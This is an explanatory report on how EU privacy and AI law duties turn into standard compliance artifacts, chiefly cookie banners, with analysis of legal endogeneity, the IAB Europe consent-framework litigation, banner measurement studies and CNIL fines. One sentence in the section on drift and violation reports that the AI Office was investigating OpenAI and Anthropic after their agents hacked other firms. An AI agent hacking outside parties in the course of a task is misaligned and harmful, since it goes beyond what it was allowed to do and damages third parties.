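# How privacy and AI laws turn into standard compliance documents that drift from their purpose

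## How a legal duty becomes a standard document

A compliance artifact is a standard document or interface that firms use to show they meet a legal duty. A familiar example is the cookie banner, which websites in Europe display because the law there requires consent before a site tracks a visitor's device. Other examples include privacy notices, risk assessment forms and the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Legislators seldom design these artifacts. They write the duty in general terms, and firms, lawyers, software vendors and regulators work out how to comply in practice. Once someone finds a workable approach, others can copy it.

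Standard forms are easy to copy, so they can spread good or bad practices to thousands of firms at once. Drift is the gap between what legislators wanted a duty to achieve and what the resulting document or banner achieves. For example, every website in Europe could display a consent banner without giving visitors any more control over their data than they had before.

### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects people whose personal data others collect and use. It covers almost any organisation that handles such data, including companies outside Europe that serve people in the EU. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, for each use it makes of the data, and people can ask to see their data or have it erased. Many of the duties concern process. Firms must keep records of what they do with data, assess risky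 uses in advance and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. National data protection authorities, such as France's CNIL, enforce the GDPR and can fine a firm up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The ePrivacy Directive, which the EU adopted in 2002 and amended in 2009, protects the confidentiality of communications and of people's devices. Under Article 5(3), anyone who wants to store or read non-essential data on a user's device needs the user's consent first. A directive works through national legislation, so each member state has its own version of the rule and chooses its own enforcer, which in many countries is the data protection authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these cookie rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and negotiations on those changes continue.

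The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels: nine banned practices, among them social scoring; "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams; limited risk; and minimal risk. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, those "with systemic risk". Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, but firms that import, distribute or use AI systems have duties too. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models and the AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. National authorities handle most of the rest.

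The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved several of the AI Act's dates.

| Date | What starts to apply under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models (models already on the market have until August 2027) |
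| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office; duties to disclose and mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

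The Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

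### How anyone knows what a law is for

Judging whether a document has drifted from a law's purpose requires knowing that purpose. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets a provision by its wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to. Lawyers call interpreting a law by its aims purposive interpretation. Legislators usually state these aims in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the reasons for the law. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

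Most EU laws have more than one aim, which makes it harder to say whether a compliance document has drifted from its purpose. The GDPR's full title covers both the protection of people and the free movement of their data. The first recital of the 2026 amendment lists four aims for the AI Act: a better internal market, wider uptake of trustworthy AI, strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. A short form that costs firms little might support innovation fairly well but fail to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Where lawmakers chose a phrase because two camps could each read it their own way, there may never have been a single intention for the document to drift from.

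A law's purpose can also change. The original AI Act required firms to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". In 2026 legislators reduced this to measures that "support the development" of literacy and added that nobody has to guarantee a particular level, citing the burden on firms, especially smaller ones. Suppose a company had met the original duty with a one-hour online course. A critic could fairly have called that drift in 2025, but a year later the same unchanged course is much closer to what the text requires. A claim of drift therefore needs evidence that legislators wanted a particular result and that the result did not occur.

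### Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity

The most developed account of how standard structures take the place of a law's aims comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlaws discrimination at work. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman asked why so much inequality by race and sex remained fifty years after the Act. She attributed it to legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law governs shape its meaning, until courts and regulators accept their practices as compliance. She divided this process into six stages, which the legal scholar Waldman goes through one by one in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

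The process begins with a vague statute. Title VII, for example, does not define discrimination or give courts a test for recognising it, so someone else has to supply both.

That job falls to human resources managers and in-house lawyers. In Edelman's account, they concluded that their task was to lower the risk of a lawsuit, which is a different goal from ending bias. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book, describes personnel and diversity experts who exaggerated the legal danger so that executives would buy more compliance measures.

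The measures were anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures, training sessions and diversity offices. They spread quickly as professionals shared them with colleagues at other companies. Some did good, but a company can also write a policy and never enforce it, or appoint a diversity officer with no power. This is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the visible signs of obeying a law without making the change legislators sought. The new structures also shape what the law means in practice. An employee with a complaint goes first to a company office, where staff decide what counts as discrimination. If the employee later sues, the company's lawyers cite that procedure in its defence.

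The final stage happens in court. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a grievance procedure did not by itself shield an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better one might have helped. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Court created a formal defence that let an employer avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. Lower courts moved in the same direction more gradually. Judges first mentioned such procedures in passing, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually sometimes took their mere existence as proof that no discrimination had occurred.

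Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to company structures more over the period, and were most likely to do so where plaintiffs had little clout and where the legal theory required judges to rule on features of an organisation that they could not observe. Privacy and AI law involve many such features, since few outsiders can see what a company does with its data or how it tested a model. The sample shows what judges accepted, but does not establish that the structures they accepted were hollow.

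Other researchers have since applied the theory to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene, according to Dobbin. In the United States, employees enforce Title VII largely by suing, so judges decide what counts as compliance. In Europe, a public authority will often decide first under the GDPR and the AI Act, and it can reject an industry's preferred form before any court considers it. For Edelman's last stage to occur in Europe, regulators would have to do much of the deferring to industry's forms.

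### Waldman's application to privacy

Waldman applied the theory to privacy law. He attended industry conferences between 2017 and 2019, interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers, engineers and vendors (one series of interviews ran for twenty months), and surveyed people at technology companies and their suppliers. He also watched webinars and read trade journals to learn how practitioners explained the law to each other. His main claim is that privacy laws fall short partly because trainings, audits and paper trails now take the place of real protection.

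He finds that the GDPR leaves room for it, just as Edelman found with Title VII. Article 25 calls for data protection "by design and by default", and the official guidance he reviewed did little to clarify what that requires. Consent must be "unambiguous" for ordinary data and "explicit" for sensitive data, with no clear explanation of the difference. Many of the clearer duties concern records and procedures, which software can produce in bulk.

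Waldman's best example of framing is the word "risk". In the GDPR it refers to risks to the people whose data a firm holds. In much of the trade literature and legal training he surveyed, it had come to mean the company's risk of fines, lawsuits and bad press. Collecting less data reduces both kinds of risk, but a firm that thinks only of its own will do no more than it must to stay out of court.

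Waldman reports an objection from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that the GDPR's vague terms become clear when read with regulators' guidance, and that the system is working as designed. He replies that official rulings come only after long investigations, by which time companies have entrenched their own reading of the law. He also cites earlier interviews in which leading privacy officers described the law as a minimum and themselves as stewards of people's data. He accepts that many privacy professionals work hard for users, and considers the process in privacy law incomplete and reversible.

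Waldman's evidence is limited because he recruited many of his interviewees at industry events and the GDPR began to apply only partway through his fieldwork. His material is strong on how people inside firms understood and handled compliance, but it does not measure whether users ended up with less privacy than the law promised them.

### Drift, violation and avoision

Some gaps between a law and its results have simpler causes than symbolic compliance. For example, a site that keeps tracking visitors who have refused is breaking the law.

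*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", for conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and benefits whoever does it. One example is Japan's use of a "scientific research" exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year. Under the AI Act, Yew and colleagues suggest, a firm could place an employee between an AI system and its decisions, then argue that the system lacks the autonomy required by the Act's definition of AI. The risk might hardly change, because people tend to over-rely on AI advice. Estimates of the cost of compliance run as high as €400,000 for some systems, and fines for the worst breaches reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so firms have a financial motive to shed duties without openly breaking them. Such tactics are still mostly hypothetical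 under the AI Act, and Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of it when they wrote.

Drift differs from avoision, in which a firm escapes a duty or moves under a lighter one. A firm whose compliance has drifted is still bound by the duty and has a document as evidence of compliance. This doesn't require scheming. A company may adopt a form in good faith because its lawyers recommend it and all its competitors use it.

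The line between drift and violation shifts as the law becomes clearer. If a regulator rules that a common form never met the legal standard, then what looked like drift was a violation all along. Parts of the AI Act remain unsettled in this way. In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents.

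### The case for standard forms

Templates can be useful, and using one doesn't always mean that compliance has drifted from the law's purpose. Without a template, each firm has to pay its own lawyers to interpret the same vague sentence, which small firms can least afford. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because of this problem. They wrote in the amendment that technical standards and guidance were late, and that applying the duties without them risked a significant increase in costs.

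Fixed headings also let a reader compare two companies' documents and notice what one left out. Forms can change what people do, too. Waldman acknowledges that checklists help staff follow rules, and that talk of fines makes executives pay attention to privacy when they would otherwise ignore it. Even Dobbin, a harsh critic of corporate equal-opportunity programmes, concedes that they sometimes promote opportunity, though he objects that companies keep them because they help in court.

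Legislators seem to have been unsure whether to standardise the plans that providers of high-risk AI systems must write for monitoring their products after sale. The original AI Act empowered the Commission to impose a template for these plans. The 2026 amendment removed that power so that providers could tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. But according to the recital that explains this change, the Commission should publish a voluntary template by September 2027, for clarity. That template may well become the standard anyway if copying it is the safest thing a lawyer can advise.

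In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Catherine Albiston, who worked with Edelman on the study of court opinions, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, how power affects which symbols take hold, and whether legal reform can limit the process. In the court opinions, judges deferred most where they could not observe what the employer was doing. This suggests an answer to her first question, that a structure outsiders can test should be harder to reduce to a formality, but the inference needs checking against cases.

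### Four questions for each case

A cookie banner and an AI company's safety report have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What did legislators want the duty to secure?** The articles and recitals usually give an answer, and sometimes several that pull apart.
2. **Who chose the form?** It may have been the legislature, a regulator, a trade body, a software vendor or simply the first large company to publish one. Edelman's theory predicts more drift where the choice fell to people whose job is to limit a company's risk.
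3. **Can an outsider check it?** Anyone with the right software can test whether a website stops tracking visitors who click "reject". Hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether its staff wrote a risk assessment before a product launched or the week after.
4. **What happened to the outcome?** The number of firms that adopted a form does not settle this. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as measurements of tracking before and after a rule took effect. Where nobody has collected any, drift remains a suspicion.

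## How the cookie consent rule became a banner

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep items in a shopper's basket from one page to the next. Others let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many different sites and build a profile of the person using it. EU legislators first wrote a rule for cookies in 2002. They did not require consent then, and they have never required websites to show a banner.

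### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC* (2002) originally let a site store or read data on a user's device if the site clearly explained what it was doing and why, and gave the user a right to refuse. Storage strictly necessary for a service the user had asked for was exempt.

In the recitals, legislators described a person's device as part of that person's private sphere and warned that spyware, web bugs and hidden identifiers could enter it without the owner's knowledge. They were less worried about cookies, which they thought could be "a legitimate and useful tool", for instance in measuring how well advertising worked. Under recital 25, a site could withhold some content from people who did not accept a cookie, as long as the cookie had a legitimate purpose.

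The European Union's *Directive 2009/136/EC* (2009) replaced the right to refuse with a consent requirement. A site may store or read non-essential data only if the user "has given his or her consent" after receiving the same clear information. According to *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), legislators were reacting mainly to copyright holders who had secretly put piracy-detecting software on people's devices, rather than to advertising cookies, but the new wording covered cookies as well.

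The rule's wording also left room for argument. "Has given" implies that consent comes first, but Article 5(3) lacks the word "prior", which legislators did use in the same directive for marketing calls and emails. Recital 66 added that users could express consent through their browser settings. *Changes to the European Union e-Privacy Directive* (2010), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted that recital and concluded that the future of online advertising in the EU would depend on how each country implemented the rule. The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of national data protection regulators, took the stricter view that people who had merely failed to block cookies had not consented. Mondaq's *Prior consent for cookies* pointed out that the recital seemed to contradict the article it was meant to explain.

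### The years of implied consent

Member states had until 25 May 2011 to write the new rule into national law. Britain, then a member, did so with *The Privacy and Electronic Communications (EC Directive) (Amendment) Regulations 2011* (2011), which allowed users to signal consent by adjusting their browser's controls. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then gave websites a grace period before enforcing the rule.

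The ICO at first discouraged sites from relying on implied consent because the public knew too little about cookies. It changed its position on 25 May 2012. The grace period ended the next day, as CMS's *How the cookie crumbles* noted. Osborne Clarke's *ICO hand brake turn on implied consent for cookies* compared the two versions of the guidance and found that a dismissive half page on implied consent had become a long section in its favour. In practice, a site could now post a notice and treat visitors who kept browsing as having agreed.

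Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, welcomed the relief for struggling sites but regretted the timing. The ICO had spent two years urging websites to solve hard design problems, and those that did so early gained little from it. Jisc expected websites to be harder to persuade next time.

Other countries read the directive differently. Fieldfisher's *Cookie 'consent' rule* (2015) found that 27 of the 31 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the consent requirement by April 2015, and sorted them by whether they required a strict opt-in or let sites infer consent from browser settings or other signs. A notice that was legal in one country could therefore be illegal in another.

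The ICO's change of position looks like the regulatory deference that Edelman's theory would predict. The notice it accepted worked much like the old right to refuse. But it isn't clear that industry pressure was the reason. Some people at the time feared a flood of pop-ups, and the ICO might have wanted to spare users that.

Early compliance was poor. Nouwens and colleagues cite a four-year study of the revised directive in which 49% of websites placed cookies before receiving consent and 28% offered no consent mechanism. The share of sites in violation stayed constant throughout.

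### The GDPR raises the standard

The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law. When the GDPR replaced the older law in May 2018, the standard for cookies rose even though the text of Article 5(3) stayed the same. Consent now had to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and users had to express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

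Scrolling past a notice does not count as consent because it is not an affirmative action. Recital 32 of the GDPR explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes, and Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Regulators have also concluded that a site must let people choose between separate purposes and must name the companies that will receive their data.

The Court of Justice went further in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. A German consumer federation sued, and Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what effective consent required. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the judges stressed that Article 5(3) permits storage only with consent based on clear and comprehensive information. They held that a pre-ticked box did not provide valid consent, even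 under the law that applied before the GDPR, so sites that had used such boxes in good faith had already been in breach. An adviser to the Court had also argued that accepting and refusing should appear on an equal footing.

### Why there is a banner at all

None of these laws mentions a banner. A site doesn't need consent if it stores only what it needs to keep people logged in, remember their baskets or protect their data. Other sites could ask for consent in another way, such as when a visitor opens a feature that depends on a cookie. Engineers had also built P3P, a system that let sites express their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft supported it in its browsers, but most site owners found it too complex, and no regulator pushed other browser makers to adopt it.

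Most sites instead kept their trackers and added a notice. Nouwens and colleagues cite an estimate that 62% of websites in Europe displayed a consent notice soon after the GDPR took effect. *Cookiescanner* (Gundelach and Herrmann, 2023) attributes the spread of these notices to the GDPR's large fines. It adds that regulators and courts decide case by case what counts as valid consent, so nobody can derive a universally acceptable design from the legislation. Website owners faced large fines and had no official model to copy, so they had good reason to buy a ready-made product.

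A site without a banner can still have trackers. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 popular websites and found 45 without a banner, which it attributed to hosting outside the EU. Nine of the 158 had neither a banner nor any way to withdraw consent, and four of those nine stored advertising or analytics cookies.

### How a consent management platform works

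The ready-made product is a consent management platform. The site owner adds a few lines of the vendor's code to each page. When someone opens the page, the code estimates the visitor's location from their IP address and looks in the browser for an earlier choice. If it finds an unexpired choice, it applies it. Otherwise it shows the banner, records the answer in the browser, and passes it to the site's advertising and analytics tools.

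The banner usually has three layers. The first has a short text, a button to accept everything and sometimes one to reject everything. The second lists purposes, such as personalisation or marketing, each with its own switch. The third lists the companies that want the data. The vendor supplies this structure, but the site owner decides which parts to use, how many clicks a refusal takes and which boxes start out ticked.

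The platform has to communicate with many companies because websites sell advertising through real-time bidding, in which software auctions the space on a page while the page loads. Bidders use data about the visitor to decide what to offer, so each company involved needs to know what the visitor agreed to. IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, developed the Transparency and Consent Framework to standardise how platforms communicate this, as DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) explains.

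The framework turns a person's choice into a short code called the TC String. It records which of a fixed list of purposes the person allowed (version 2.2 has eleven) and which registered companies may act on that permission. Companies with code on the page can request the string from the consent platform or receive it in the web addresses their code calls. Kancherla and colleagues found 4,445 strings in web addresses alone on a sample of 281 sites that used either the framework or OneTrust, the most popular consent platform.

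IAB Europe's standard does not specify which of the purposes need consent, so each platform must work that out. The consent string also has no protection against tampering, so any company that receives it could alter it and pass it on. When a string signals consent, the recipient cannot tell from the string alone whether a person clicked "accept" or software filled it in. Nouwens and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,426 sites in which 12.3% sent a consent signal before the visitor had made a choice.

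### Who answers for the framework

The Belgian Data Protection Authority began receiving complaints about the framework in 2019. In February 2022 it fined IAB Europe €250,000 for several GDPR breaches, including the lack of a proper legal basis for processing personal data, according to Hunton's *Belgian DPA Approves IAB Europe's Action Plan for Consent Framework* (2023).

The dispute was largely about whether the organisation that writes a standard is responsible for what others do with it. Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and carries most of the legal duties. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. According to Alliance Digitale's *FAQ* (2025), an advertising industry summary, the Belgian authority found that IAB Europe was a joint controller of both the strings and the later use of personal data under the framework.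 IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, and that court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

Hogan Lovells' *IAB Europe and the allocation of liabilities for the TCF* describes the Court of Justice's March 2024 ruling. The court held that a TC String is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe is a joint controller because its rules play a decisive part in how companies record people's preferences. But IAB Europe isn't responsible for what companies later do with the data unless it also helps decide that.

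The Market Court applied this on 14 May 2025. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court annulled the 2022 decision for procedural reasons but endorsed the authority's reasoning and confirmed the fine. The court also rejected the finding that IAB Europe was a joint controller for processing within OpenRTB, the protocol that runs the advertising auctions.

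Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the annulment and the narrower view of its responsibility. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quotes Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who said the decision showed that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". Ryan is closer to the court's findings about the strings, but IAB Europe is right that the judges declined to hold it responsible for the auctions. Lewis Silkin's *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB for GDPR violations* (2025) points out that the ruling covered version 2.0 of the framework but not version 2.2.

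In January 2023 the Belgian authority approved IAB Europe's plan for fixing the framework and gave the association six months to carry it out. IAB Europe also challenged this approval, arguing that parts of the plan assumed the wider responsibility that the court later rejected. On 7 January 2026 the Market Court annulled the approval and ordered the authority to reassess the plan with a narrower scope, according to PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win*. The fine had been confirmed, but more than six years after the first complaints the authority had no valid plan for changing the framework.

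### The first large measurement of banner design

Nouwens and colleagues wanted to know how many banners met even the law's basic requirements. In September 2019 they ran a scraper, a program that visits websites and records what it finds, on the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK. It looked for the five most common consent platforms (Quantcast, OneTrust, TrustArc, Cookiebot and Crownpeak) and captured usable data from 680 sites.

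They checked three conditions that software can test. Consent had to be an explicit act, such as clicking a button. Rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything. No box for an optional purpose or company could be ticked in advance.

Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three. About a third accepted some form of implied consent, and 16.8% of all sites counted visiting the site as consent. Half had no button to reject everything, and just 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. Optional boxes came pre-ticked on 56.2% of sites.

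The 11.8% is an upper limit because the scraper did not check whether the text was clear, whether the buttons differed in colour or size, or whether the site obeyed the user's choice. The amount of information was also a problem. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315, and where sites described these companies, the average reader would have needed about half an hour to read the descriptions.

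Responsibility for the failures is harder to assign. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used Quantcast, whose banners never relied on implied consent. Four of the five platforms had at least one site that passed, so their software could produce a lawful design. But the vendors were selling compliance products that customers could easily configure to break the law, because popular set-up tools let site owners choose implied consent even after saying they wanted to detect European visitors.

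The differences between platforms have lasted. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) found a reject button on 55% of pages that used Cookiebot and 13% of those that used Cookies Consent. It concluded that website owners, not the platforms, had driven most of the improvement since 2018.

### What one button is worth

Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether design changes what people choose. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited in daily life. Each person saw eight designs four times. The researchers chose Americans because, in Europe, real banners would have appeared on top of the test versions.

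Removing the reject button from the first page raised the probability of consent by 22.0 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page and 23.1 points for banners that did not. Showing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Blocking the page did not change how people answered, though they ignored banners almost four times as often as pop-ups.

Suppose a million people visit a website and all answer its cookie banner, and 500,000 of them accept when both buttons are on the first page. The experiment suggests that moving the reject button to a second page would raise that number to between 720,000 and 730,000. The site would then have a record of consent from almost half of the people who would otherwise have refused, even though their views on tracking had not changed.

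These figures are illustrative. The 50% starting point is an assumption, and if only 60% of visitors answered, the gain would fall to between 132,000 and 138,000. The experiment was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the blocking pop-up runs from 15 to 29 points, or about 150,000 to 290,000 extra consents. Most participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues expect such people to handle consent screens better than average, so the effect on the general public might be larger. But Europeans who have seen thousands of banners may have learned where to find the second page.

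The experiment also casts doubt on the detailed menus behind the first page. The GDPR requires specific consent, and the platforms supply switches for it in these menus, but about 93% of interactions never went past the first page. Only 17 of 1,280 answers expressed a choice of particular purposes or companies.

Other design tricks have had mixed results. Nouwens and colleagues cite an experiment in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected. Gundelach and Herrmann report that one team found that highlighting the accept button with colour increased acceptance, but two later teams could not confirm this, perhaps because people had got used to the trick. One of the later teams found a strong effect from showing the refusal as a plain link instead of a button.

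### Newer dark patterns

Reject buttons have become more common since 2019, partly because of pressure from regulators, but some sites now put the obstacles to refusing cookies elsewhere. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) built a tool to find these newer dark patterns and ran it on 14,000 websites between January and October 2025. The tool found banners on 838 sites in the EU sample.

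| What the tool found | Share of 838 EU sites with banners |
|---|---|
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting | 61% |
| Cookies set before the visitor answers | 44% |
| No way to withdraw consent that the tool could find | 42% |
| Cookies still set after the visitor refuses | 23% |
| Visitor must pay to refuse | 8% |

The broad finding, that many sites still track people before or despite their answer, agrees with earlier work, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The tool can count a cookie set after a refusal even if the site needs that cookie to function, so the 23% probably includes some lawful behaviour. Its results also show that none of the 838 sites put the refusal option on a second layer, which is hard to reconcile with the 61% where refusing took more clicks.

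### What happens when someone withdraws consent

Kancherla and colleagues tested the right to withdraw consent, which most banner studies had ignored. Between March and June 2024, they visited popular websites from inside the EU, accepted all cookies, and then tried to undo that choice.

About half of the 158 sites in the main sample let users reach the option to withdraw consent in one step or none, for example through a floating icon or a link at the foot of the page. Another 35 hid it inside a privacy or cookie policy, and 32 sent users elsewhere, such as to their browser settings or an email address. About 77% of sites with a consent platform had an easy route, compared with about 31% of the rest.

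Kancherla and colleagues found that advertising or analytics cookies remained in the browser after withdrawal on 69 of the 120 sites that let users withdraw consent through the site's own pages. They also studied 136 sites that used IAB Europe's framework and allowed withdrawal. On 101 of them, at least one outside company that had received the user's acceptance did not receive the withdrawal. On 45, none of the companies they tracked received it.

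This makes the TC String misleading as evidence. An advertising company can show a regulator a string that records a genuine acceptance, even though the user withdrew that consent long ago. The string was supposed to carry people's choices through the advertising system, but on these sites it carried acceptance more reliably than withdrawal.

The researchers used software to guess which cookies were for advertising. They could not observe messages that companies send directly between their servers, so some companies may have learned of the withdrawal that way. Sites handled first-time refusals much better than withdrawals. Only three of 150 framework sites stored an acceptance after the user clicked "reject".

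### The publishers' case

Publishers and advertisers say that tracking pays for free content. An advertiser will usually pay more to reach someone likely to buy, and a news site that loses this income has to find it elsewhere. EU legislators accepted part of this argument in 2002, when they described cookies as useful for advertising and let sites withhold content from readers who didn't accept them.

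Some publishers now let readers choose between being tracked and paying. Singh and colleagues describe a German site that asked readers for €4 to opt out and allowed 207 outside companies to profile those who did not pay. Supporters call this a clear and transparent choice. Critics, including European regulators, argue that consent is not freely given when refusing it costs money. The law is still unsettled, and prices vary widely between sites.

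The funding argument supports asking people for consent, or for money, but it does little to justify a banner that gets consent by hiding the option to refuse. In the million-visitor example, a site that adds a reject button could lose more than 200,000 people from its tracked audience while competitors keep theirs, which explains why publishers resist the change. Nouwens, Kancherla, Singh and their colleagues measured banners and cookies, not revenue, so their studies cannot show how much journalism or other free content depends on tracking those people.

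Publishers also say that the rules were unclear, and they have a good case for the early years. Legislators endorsed in a recital the use of browser settings to give consent, but regulators rejected it. The ICO reversed its guidance a day before enforcement was due to start, and neighbouring countries disagreed about whether consent needed a click. National authorities still differ on where a site should put its withdrawal option.

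That defence is much weaker for some of the designs that Nouwens and colleagues found in 2019. The GDPR had explicitly ruled out pre-ticked boxes, yet more than half the sites in their sample still used them sixteen months after the regulation took effect.

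## What fines, complaints and guidance did to the banner

By late 2019 the rules on consent were fairly clear, but most banners still broke them. Over the next few years regulators published guidance, campaigners sent hundreds of complaints, and France imposed very large fines. Banners improved during this period, though most still did not comply in 2024. It is harder to tell which of these efforts caused the improvement.

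### Six years of banners from web archives

Dimova and colleagues compiled the longest record of cookie banners. Most earlier studies had measured banners at a single moment, but this one followed the same sites over time, using two public archives of old web pages. Its software opened each archived page in a browser, looked for a cookie banner and sorted the buttons by what they did. The study covered 11,364 websites from the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024.

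The software found a banner on 2,479 of these sites throughout the period. In September 2018, 73 of them (2.94%) let visitors either accept or reject cookies. By September 2024, 760 (30.66%) did, but the software still found no reject button on more than two-thirds of the sites.

Most of the improvement came in two bursts. The first was in 2022, after the French fines and a wave of complaints. The second, from December 2023 to September 2024, was slightly larger, but Dimova and colleagues are less sure of its cause. They suggest that European guidelines on the ePrivacy Directive, published in late 2023, may have contributed.

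A reject button is only a proxy for compliance. In the comparisons between countries and between vendors, a reject option counted wherever it appeared in the banner, even behind a settings menu, a weaker test than some regulators apply. The study also didn't measure whether sites honored users' rejections.

The software also caught only 53.2% of the banners that the researchers found when they checked 500 websites by hand. It misses about a third of the banners that lack a reject button, so true compliance may be lower than the headline figure. The main archive saved its pages from the United States, where some European sites don't show a banner. But the researchers used the same method for every year, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

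One of the study's five authors, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL, the French regulator whose fines the study credits for much of the rise in its counts. Other researchers could repeat the counts because the archives are public, but the explanation for the rise depends more on judgement.

### The French fines

On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Visitors to google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could accept all cookies with one click, but needed several to refuse them. On Facebook, the button for refusing was at the bottom of a second window and was labelled "Accept cookies".

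The CNIL reasoned that people who open a website want to get to its content quickly, so many will accept if refusing takes longer, and that consent given for that reason is not free. The CNIL gave both companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting for users in France, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they were late.

The CNIL acted under the French law that implements the ePrivacy Directive rather than the GDPR. The GDPR normally sends a case to the authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters, which was Ireland for both companies. The directive has no such rule, so the French regulator could proceed alone.

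The effects went beyond France. Dimova and colleagues report that Google announced a new banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU, and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, made similar changes outside France. They also found that about 16% more ordinary French websites had a reject option by March 2022, and that a further 22% added one by September, after Google's announcement.

This is the best evidence that a fine changed the behaviour of companies that had not been fined. The sample is small, since only 81 of the French sites had a banner throughout the six years, and 34 of those had a reject option at the end. Reject buttons were also spreading elsewhere in Europe in 2022, so some of the French sites might have added one without the fine.

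The CNIL's later cases also covered whether companies respected users' choices about cookies. In December 2022 it fined Microsoft €60 million and TikTok €5 million, in both cases largely because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. A year later it fined Yahoo €10 million for setting advertising cookies without users' agreement and for warning users of its email service that they would lose access if they withdrew consent. In 2024 it fined the telecoms company Orange €50 million, partly for reading cookies after people had withdrawn their consent.

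In September 2025 the CNIL fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million because its site set cookies as soon as visitors arrived and its refusal option did not work properly. On the same day the CNIL fined Google €325 million, partly for how it obtained consent to advertising cookies when people created an account, and partly for showing adverts between emails in Gmail. A site can't avoid this kind of penalty just by adding a button. Dimova and colleagues' data end in September 2024, too early to show whether these larger fines changed what other sites do.

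### Guidance compared with cases

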